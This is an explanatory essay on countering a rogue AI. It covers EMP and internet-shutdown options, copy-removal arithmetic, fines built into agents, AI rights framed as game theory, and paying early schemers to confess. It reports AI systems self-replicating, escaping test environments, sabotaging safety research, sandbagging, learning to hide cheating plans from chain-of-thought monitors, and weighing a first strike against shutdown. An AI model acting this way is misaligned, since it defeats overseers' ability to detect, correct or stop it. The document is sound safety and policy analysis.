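If an AI had already spread around the world and threatened a catastrophe, cancelling cloud accounts would probably be too slow. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three measures that the United States might be able to take alone and quickly. It deliberately leaves out attempts to deter or persuade the AI, as well as local measures such as cutting the power to a data centre. Vermeer is a scientist at RAND and also worked on the exercise.

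The first measure is to detonate nuclear weapons high above the ground, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics below. A strong pulse covers only about 100,000 square kilometres per weapon, so covering a tenth of the world's land, about 15 million square kilometres, would take 150 detonations. The effect on the chips would still be uncertain, because buildings absorb part of the pulse. Metal walls without windows can cut it to a tenth, and large data centres may be among the better protected targets. Power grids are more vulnerable, but people need them to respond to the AI. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for the start of a war and retaliate.

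Shutting down the internet would be meant to stop copies of the AI from spreading and coordinating. The American government might be able to disrupt the system that translates website names into numeric addresses, since nine of the 12 organisations that run its top level are based in the United States. But other servers store the system's records temporarily, and a capable AI could use the numeric addresses directly. Cutting the physical connections would be even harder, with more than 600 undersea cables in service or planned and over 1,000 exchange points where networks meet. Even a successful shutdown would leave all existing copies of the AI running, and people would have to find and stop them without the internet. Similarly, sinkholing cut off the Conficker worm's instructions but did not clean any infected computers.

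Vermeer's third option is to use specialised AI against the rogue one. One version would spread to the same computers and use up their processing power so that the rogue AI had less. Another would find and delete its copies. The defenders could use whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to gather chips where it could. Vermeer thinks this approach is more likely to work than the other two, but calls it highly speculative. A program strong enough to beat a rogue AI might need so much independence that people would lose control of it too.

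He concludes that existing tools may not be effective against an AI that has already spread worldwide, and that governments should put more effort into prevention and into agreeing on plans with partners beforehand. If officials can identify the data centres involved, he expects that cutting their power would be better than using an electromagnetic pulse. The case for extreme measures is therefore weakest against the AI that needs the most chips, because it can run in the fewest places.

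### Easier to starve, harder to finish off

One view is that an AI is easier to stop than a criminal gang by cutting off its computers. LockBit's members could still think, talk to one another and plan without their servers, but a model can do nothing without chips. It also needs them continuously, whereas a gang needs a server only while it is working. A large model would have to get its chips from a limited number of data centres, where somebody pays for the electricity and can shut it off. Stored weights are easy to keep (119 GB fits on a memory stick), but they do nothing until a person or a copy that is still running starts them.

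Air and colleagues, however, warn that once an agent has left its original computers and begun to copy itself, "there is no single off switch". Each copying step in their tests took 30 to 60 minutes, whereas companies took a median of 10 days to detect an intrusion, according to a 2024 report they cite. Arresting a gang's leader may deprive the gang of skills and contacts, but any surviving copy of a model has everything the lost copies had, except what those copies had learned since they separated.

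Both views can be right, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose a copy finds one suitable computer every five days and installs itself on one in three of them. Each copy then produces about 0.067 new ones a day. If defenders remove 10% of the copies every day, so that a copy lasts about ten days on average, the total shrinks by 3.3% a day. At that rate, it takes about four and a half months to go from 100 copies to one.

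If defenders remove 20% of the copies a day, they reach the last one in about a month. If they remove only 5% a day, the number of copies doubles roughly every six weeks. The one-in-three success rate is the 27-billion-parameter model's rate on easy targets, and the five days are invented, so the real figures could be very different. Still, the example shows that defenders can keep reducing the number of copies for months without removing them all, and that the remaining copies can multiply again if defenders let up.

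Which view fits better depends on how large a model has to be to cause serious harm and keep itself supplied. If that takes a hundred H100s, a few cloud companies and chip suppliers could probably cut off the AI's computing power, but it has far more places to run if one older chip is enough. Air and colleagues expect the required hardware to get cheaper, and note that their 27-billion-parameter model is already within the size range for high-end consumer graphics cards. In that case, cutting off large data centres would still limit how many copies could run and how capable they were, but would be much less likely to remove the last copy.

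## Proposals to make an AI deterrable: built-in penalties, rights and deals

Defenders can cut off an AI's chips without knowing its goals, but they may not find every copy. Some lawyers and AI safety researchers have proposed ways to give an AI a reason not to attack. One idea is to build penalties into the AI's calculations, which would raise *S* in Becker's rule, the harm punishment does to the attacker. Other proposals would grant AI systems legal rights or pay them to cooperate, which would mainly raise *A*, the value of the lawful alternative.

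### A trading agent that counts fines

Nerantzi and Sartor (2024) argue in *‘Hard AI Crime’* that lawyers should worry less about whom to blame for an AI agent's crime and more about how to deter the agent. In their example, a company tells an agent to make as much money as it can on the stock market, and the agent discovers *spoofing*, or placing large orders and cancelling them before they go through to mislead other traders. Nobody at the company intended this or could reasonably have foreseen it, so no person is guilty of an intentional crime. Blaming the agent makes little sense either, because it does not respond to moral reasons.

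Becker's theory describes people imperfectly, since they often misjudge risks. People also have moral rights that limit what a state may do to one person to deter others. Nerantzi and Sartor think the theory suits a *machina economica* much better, an AI that multiplies the value it gives each possible outcome by that outcome's probability and chooses the action with the highest total. In their example, the authorities detect manipulation 20% of the time.

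| Action | Value if detected | Value if undetected | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulate the market, no sanction | 8 | 10 | 9.6 |
| Manipulate the market, sanction of 100 | −92 | 10 | −10.4 |
| Trade lawfully | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Manipulation brings in 10, and detection reduces that by 2 through lost reputation. Without a sanction, the expected value of manipulation is 9.6, which is more than 2, so the agent manipulates the market. With a sanction of 100, the expected value falls to (0.2 × −92) + (0.8 × 10) = −10.4, so the agent trades lawfully.

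Nerantzi and Sartor say that a criminal sanction should exceed both the harm done and the offender's gain, but at a 20% chance of detection, that may not be enough. A sanction of 12 exceeds the gain of 10 but still leaves manipulation worth 7.2, and only a sanction above 38 makes lawful trading the better choice. Detection matters just as much, because if the agent got better at hiding and the chance of detection fell below about 8%, even a sanction of 100 would not deter it.

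They think the sanction should be finite because breaking a law is sometimes justified, for example in an emergency, and because the authorities may accuse the wrong agent.

### Who installs the penalty?

The trading agent has no money of its own, but its goal is its user's profit, so a fine can affect its choice if somebody makes sure that it counts the user's fines as losses. Nerantzi and Sartor would require the companies that deploy such agents to maintain this mechanism. The Max Planck Institute's *AI Crime*, a research project with a similar approach, concludes that the only candidates for punishment are people who fail to build in such a mechanism or who delegate carelessly. The law would therefore threaten the deployer with punishment, and the deployer would make the agent take penalties into account.

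A developer who can reliably make an agent treat spoofing as carrying a penalty of 100 could presumably also make it refuse to spoof. Nerantzi and Sartor accept that this is feasible but prefer penalties, partly because the agent could then use the same calculation for crimes and civil disputes. In civil law, it is sometimes better for a company to break a contract and pay damages, which an agent with a flat ban on breaking contracts could not do.

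That is a sensible reason for a company whose agents do what it built them to do. It does not help with an AI that training left caring about something else, because the fine would not figure in its decisions. A copy that has escaped and no longer serves its user would have no reason to consider the user's losses. Current language models also do not reliably take fines into account. In the experiment by Okamoto and colleagues, some of the purchasing assistants obeyed a regulation less often after learning of a small fine than when the prompt mentioned none.

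The proposal therefore fits a faulty product better than an AI with its own goals. Still, the agents that attacked Hugging Face behaved much more like a faulty product, since they were trying to pass a test that OpenAI had set. OpenAI could have made the penalty for leaving the test environment outweigh the reward for passing, if it could detect departures often enough.

A more radical proposal is to convict the AI itself. This is coherent in theory, since companies can already be guilty of crimes although they have no minds, and some offences require no guilty mind at all. Convicting an AI might also deter others and express society's condemnation. But it would have significant drawbacks and require radical changes to the law. Modest changes to the criminal laws that apply to people, perhaps with wider civil liability, would deal with the same harm more simply.

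### What penalties in training can teach

Developers already use penalties to shape AI systems. During training, a model receives reward for some results and loses it for others, and the training process adjusts the model's weights to make rewarded behaviour more likely. Reasoning models also write out their thinking before they act, so a developer could penalise a model whenever this text reveals a plan to cheat.

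Suppose that cheating earns a reward of 10 and honest work earns 2, and that a monitor takes away 10 whenever it finds a written plan to cheat. Cheating openly then earns less than honest work, but cheating without writing down the plan still earns 10. Unless something else detects the cheating itself, training will favour a model that cheats and does not mention it.

Experiments have found this kind of effect, which Lemieux and Abouzeid compare to restrictive deterrence. The sanction makes the offence less visible without ending it, as when a drug dealer switches to coded language.

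But the dealer and the model change in different ways. The dealer chooses his words carefully because he knows about the police and expects arrest. A model in training need not expect anything. It may become less likely to write the kind of sentence that lowered its reward, much as a breeder can produce a quieter dog without the dog knowing why. The dealer may also speak plainly again once the police lose interest, but the model's change is in its weights, so every copy inherits it.

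This makes such penalties risky even if they reduce some cheating. A developer that trains its models not to reveal bad plans may lose the early warning that a monitor could get from their reasoning. OpenAI thinks a monitor would have caught such a warning in the Hugging Face case. Penalising the act instead of the written plan avoids part of the problem, but only as far as the developer can detect the act.

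### Why an AI might strike first

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein consider AI systems that have goals people do not share and that nobody has managed to fix. These systems can predict what others will do and are about as capable as people. Weaker systems are easy to control, and much stronger ones may have nothing to fear from humans.

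Such an AI is legally the property of the company that made it, so the company has the right to switch it off or retrain it. The company also has reason to, because it would rather use its computers for a system that does what it wants. The AI therefore already expects to lose everything it is trying to achieve, and threatening it with a further penalty for bad behaviour adds little. In the shutdown calculation, too, an unconditional threat provoked attacks instead of deterring them.

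Salib and Goldstein model this as a game in which each side either attacks or leaves the other alone. For humans, "attack" includes shutting the AI down, retraining it or taking total control of it. For the AI, it means permanently disabling humanity's ability to interfere. In each cell, the first number is the AI's payoff and the second is the humans'. The numbers are invented, and only their order and relative size matter.

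| Before rights | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| **AI leaves humans alone** | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If humans hold back, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. Attacking is better for the AI in both cases, and the same reasoning applies to humans. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although both would get 3,000 if neither did. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off than if they had cooperated.

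The result depends on the assumption that striking first is advantageous. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other payoffs would produce a different game, but they chose this one partly because it is the hardest to escape.

### Why a right not to be shut down may fail

An obvious remedy is to promise the AI that nobody will delete it. The conditional threat in the shutdown calculation relied on such a promise, because the threat could deter an attack only if the AI believed that obeying would keep it running.

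Salib and Goldstein find this promise fragile. In their version, the company may still make the AI work for it but must treat it somewhat better, so the payoffs are 1,500 for an obedient AI and 3,500 for humans. Both sides have a reason to keep to this arrangement, because the AI would get only 1,000 from a fight and humans would get only 3,000 from leaving the AI alone.

Now suppose war is more destructive, so that a one-sided attack yields 3,999 instead of 5,000. The original game is still a prisoner's dilemma, but this remedy no longer works. Humans would have to give the AI more than 1,000 to make obedience worthwhile, which would leave them with less than 2,999. They would do better to leave the AI alone, and it could then attack them.

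The AI also has reason to distrust the promise, because the company gives up whatever the AI gains and so will always be tempted to break it. If humans expect the AI to grow stronger, they have another reason to attack early, while they can still win.

### How contracts change the game

Salib and Goldstein would instead give AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue people who damage them or what they own. Companies already have these rights. For example, an AI might invent a vaccine in exchange for an hour of computing time that it can use as it likes. Each side would be tempted to take what the other offered and give nothing back, but a contract would let a court make the cheater pay damages.

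The two sides could not rely on a peace treaty, because if one side destroyed the other, there might be no court left and nobody to sue. But a court can enforce a small trade, and the sides can trade repeatedly. In the model, each trade is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 trades each has gained 5,001, slightly more than it could get from a surprise attack.

| After rights | Humans attack | Humans trade |
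|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| **AI trades** | 0 / 5,000 | more than 5,000 / more than 5,000 |

The AI and humans each now do better by trading if the other will keep trading. Peaceful trade has become an *equilibrium*, meaning that neither side can gain by changing its choice alone.

However, mutual attack is still an equilibrium. If the AI expects humans to attack, it gets 1,000 by fighting back and nothing by trading. Rights therefore make peace possible but not certain, and the outcome depends on what each side expects the other to do.

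The table shows how much trust the AI would need. If *p* is the chance that humans will trade and *V* is the total value of trading, trading is worth *pV* to the AI and attacking is worth 5,000*p* + 1,000(1 − *p*). When *V* is 5,001, the AI should trade only if it is more than 99.9% sure that humans will too. When *V* is 10,000, a chance of about 17% is enough. So the proposal works best when trading is worth much more than attacking.

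Trade also has to last, and each side has to care about the distant future. Salib and Goldstein leave discounting out of the simple model and say that including it would generally just require more trades. This is true only for very patient players. If each trade counts for 99% as much as the one before, an endless series is worth only 3/(1 − 0.99) = 300. For the series to be worth more than a surprise attack, the percentage has to be above 99.94%, or each trade has to be worth much more than 3. A small risk after each trade that the AI will be retired has the same effect as discounting.

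Contracts would therefore give a model with long-term goals something to lose, but they would do much less to deter an agent whose only goal is to finish its current task, like the agents in the Hugging Face attack.

### What humans would have to sell

The AI also has to want something from people. At first it might want their computers and electricity, but once it had bought enough, people would have little left to offer except their work. Salib and Goldstein argue that human work could stay valuable even after AI systems do every job better, because of *comparative advantage*.

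For example, suppose that in an hour an AI can produce 100 designs or make 10 repairs, while a person can produce one design or make one repair. The AI gives up 10 designs for each repair it makes, while the person gives up only one. If the AI gives the person five designs for each repair, both gain, even though the AI is better at both jobs.

This shows that the AI gains more from trading with people than from ignoring them, but not that it gains more from trading than from taking their land and power stations, which is the comparison that matters for safety. Salib and Goldstein accept that if humans have nothing left to offer, the AI will again do best by attacking. The danger would come sooner if both sides knew which trade would be the last, because each would have reason to attack just before it, and then to attack before the other side did.

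They also point to evidence that trade makes people less violent. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. The experiment is the stronger evidence, because places that trade may already have been more peaceful. But this evidence all concerns people with broadly similar needs and abilities, so it offers only limited support for a claim about AI.

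### Does property make the AI more dangerous?

Rights would give an AI resources that defenders have tried to keep from attackers. An AI with a bank account and the right to sign contracts could rent chips openly, and the law would protect its savings even if it planned to use them for an attack.

The best reply is that an AI that owns property has something to lose. A court can fine an AI only if it has money to take. Salib and Goldstein also see private rights as the basis for imposing legal duties on AI systems later. A lawful AI would also have to use banks and cloud companies that keep records. The risk seems acceptable if the AI has more to gain from lawful business than from using hidden resources, but that is hard to judge when nobody knows its goals.

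Copies raise a further problem, because if one copy breaks a contract, a court has to decide whether to take the property of the others. Salib and Goldstein leave open how to count AI systems, but suggest that copies with the same goals might act as a single party. Holding all of them responsible would then make sense, because a loss to one would matter to the rest.

### Paying an AI to confess

Rights would take years to establish, but a developer could offer a single model a deal much sooner. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and Buck Shlegeris, 2025) proposes paying misaligned models to cooperate. A *schemer* is an AI that secretly and strategically works against its developers. An early schemer is one too weak to have more than about a 1% chance of gaining significant control over the future.

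The proposal's main example is a hypothetical model in 2028 that would like to seize power but knows it would probably fail, so it mostly does its job and quietly sabotages some safety research. By the end of the year, it has been replaced by a more capable misaligned model, which goes on to take over. The early model gains nothing from this unless its successor happens to share its goals or chooses to reward it.

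The developer could make the early model a better offer by promising to donate money to a foundation that represents the model's interests if the model reveals its misalignment, points out security flaws and stops its sabotage. Trustees would hold most of the money until people could check whether the model had kept its word. The developer would also train the model on documents about the deal, so that copies working elsewhere would know about it.

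Humans have an advantage over the future model in this bargaining because they already exist and can negotiate. Developers could strengthen their position by changing the training data between generations, so that a successor would be less likely to share the early model's goals.

### What could an AI want, and how much would it cost?

Some goals would take few resources to satisfy. Redwood Research suggests that an AI might care about its own wellbeing or a cause such as animal welfare. It might also want something strange, like a large number of paperclips, but care little about getting more once it had plenty. Such an AI might choose a modest but reliable payment over even a good chance of world domination.

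An AI that always wants more is harder to satisfy. Suppose it values any share of the world's future resources in proportion to its size, and has a 1% chance of taking everything. If it trusts the developer completely, it should accept any share above 1%. If it thinks there is only a 50% chance that the developer will keep the deal, it needs more than 2%. With the same level of trust, it needs more than 60% if its chance of taking over rises to 30%, and no offer is large enough if that chance reaches 50%. A larger offer can make up for some distrust, but the AI may suspect a trick if the offer is implausibly generous.

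*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* treats it as a serious obstacle that no AI company has the authority to promise 2% of humanity's future. It also warns that deals may be useful only for a short period. At first, the developer may control the model so well that the developer doesn't need to pay it. After a sudden jump in ability, the model may be able to take far more than the developer can offer, even if the offer is $100 billion.

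Rewards can fail in the opposite way when an AI is very easy to satisfy. If the developer can give the AI what it wants with almost no money or effort, withholding it may be morally wrong. But if the developer provides it unconditionally, as with Anthropic's promise to preserve its models' weights, the developer can no longer use it as a reward. Someone else might also offer the AI more, including a future AI that the model expects to reward it.

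### Can either side trust the other?

An AI cannot sue a developer for breaking a promise, which is one reason to give the money to a separate foundation. Developers could also build trust by making small deals now and paying promptly. But they often lie to models in safety tests, and some researchers train models to accept false statements. A model that knows this could reasonably suspect that an offer was another test. Mythos 5 explained away signs that it was on the real internet, so a real offer may be hard to recognise.

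The model might also cheat the developer by accepting the deal and continuing its sabotage in ways that nobody can detect. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* therefore favours trading for things that people can check immediately. For instance, a model can demonstrate that it had been deliberately underperforming on a test, but people can verify a promise never to seize power only much later, if at all.

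Confessing is also risky for the model, which normally forgets the conversation while the developer remembers it. The developer might use the confession to retrain the model and never pay. A commenter on *Making deals with early schemers* suggests an offer that requires no confession. The developer would announce that it will pay a model if later tools show that the model passed up opportunities for sabotage, so a model could accept by behaving well.

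A model might also falsely confess to being misaligned because it had read about such deals, or because the question seemed to call for that answer. To avoid rewarding this, Redwood Research would pay only models that really were scheming and could help. Another commenter would pay something for an admission and more for convincing evidence, and expects that offering deals to weaker models would already produce useful results.

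Anthropic ran replays in which it gave its internal research model a way to quit. These are related evidence, but they did not test a deal. The model was stuck on a task and lost nothing by quitting, so the result does not show whether a scheming AI would give up a plan in return for payment.

### Rewards or threats?

A commenter imagines an AI that can make 10 paperclips by cooperating with humans or 100 by rebelling successfully, and suggests making a failed rebellion as unpleasant for it as possible. If failure leaves the AI with nothing, it should rebel when its chance of success is above 10%. If failure is as bad for it as 100 paperclips are good, it should rebel only when that chance is above 55%. But humans could get the same result without a threat by raising the reward for cooperation from 10 paperclips to 55.

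A reply in the same discussion calls the threat immoral and quotes the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's case against such threats. AI systems may have interests that matter morally, and their makers created them without giving them a way to decline the work. Carlsmith thinks any punishment should at least be humane and proportionate, as it should be for people. He also objects on practical grounds that carrying out a threat means harming someone when this no longer serves any other purpose, and that powerful agents doing this to one another could make the future terrible for everyone. An AI might also adopt a policy of never giving in to threats, in which case the threat would achieve nothing.

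This objection applies most strongly to penalties meant only to deter. It applies much less to switching off an AI in the middle of an attack, which stops the attack whether or not it deters others.

One commenter objects to rewards by comparing them to negotiating with terrorists. The reply is that refusing to pay a ransom removes a kidnapper's reason to take hostages, whereas an early schemer is already misaligned before anyone offers it money, and people are better off if it accepts than if it stays silent. This answers the objection for a model that only sells its help. It works less well for a model that starts causing trouble in order to be paid to stop, which is why Redwood Research's conditions matter.

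The taxonomy also mentions a possible offer of sanctuary to AI systems that have already escaped, where they could live on an allowance instead of trying to take over. Such a retirement might last no longer than the one GandCrab's operators announced. One copy of an escaped AI could also accept the allowance while another continued the attack, so the offer would have to depend on the behaviour of every copy that people could trace.
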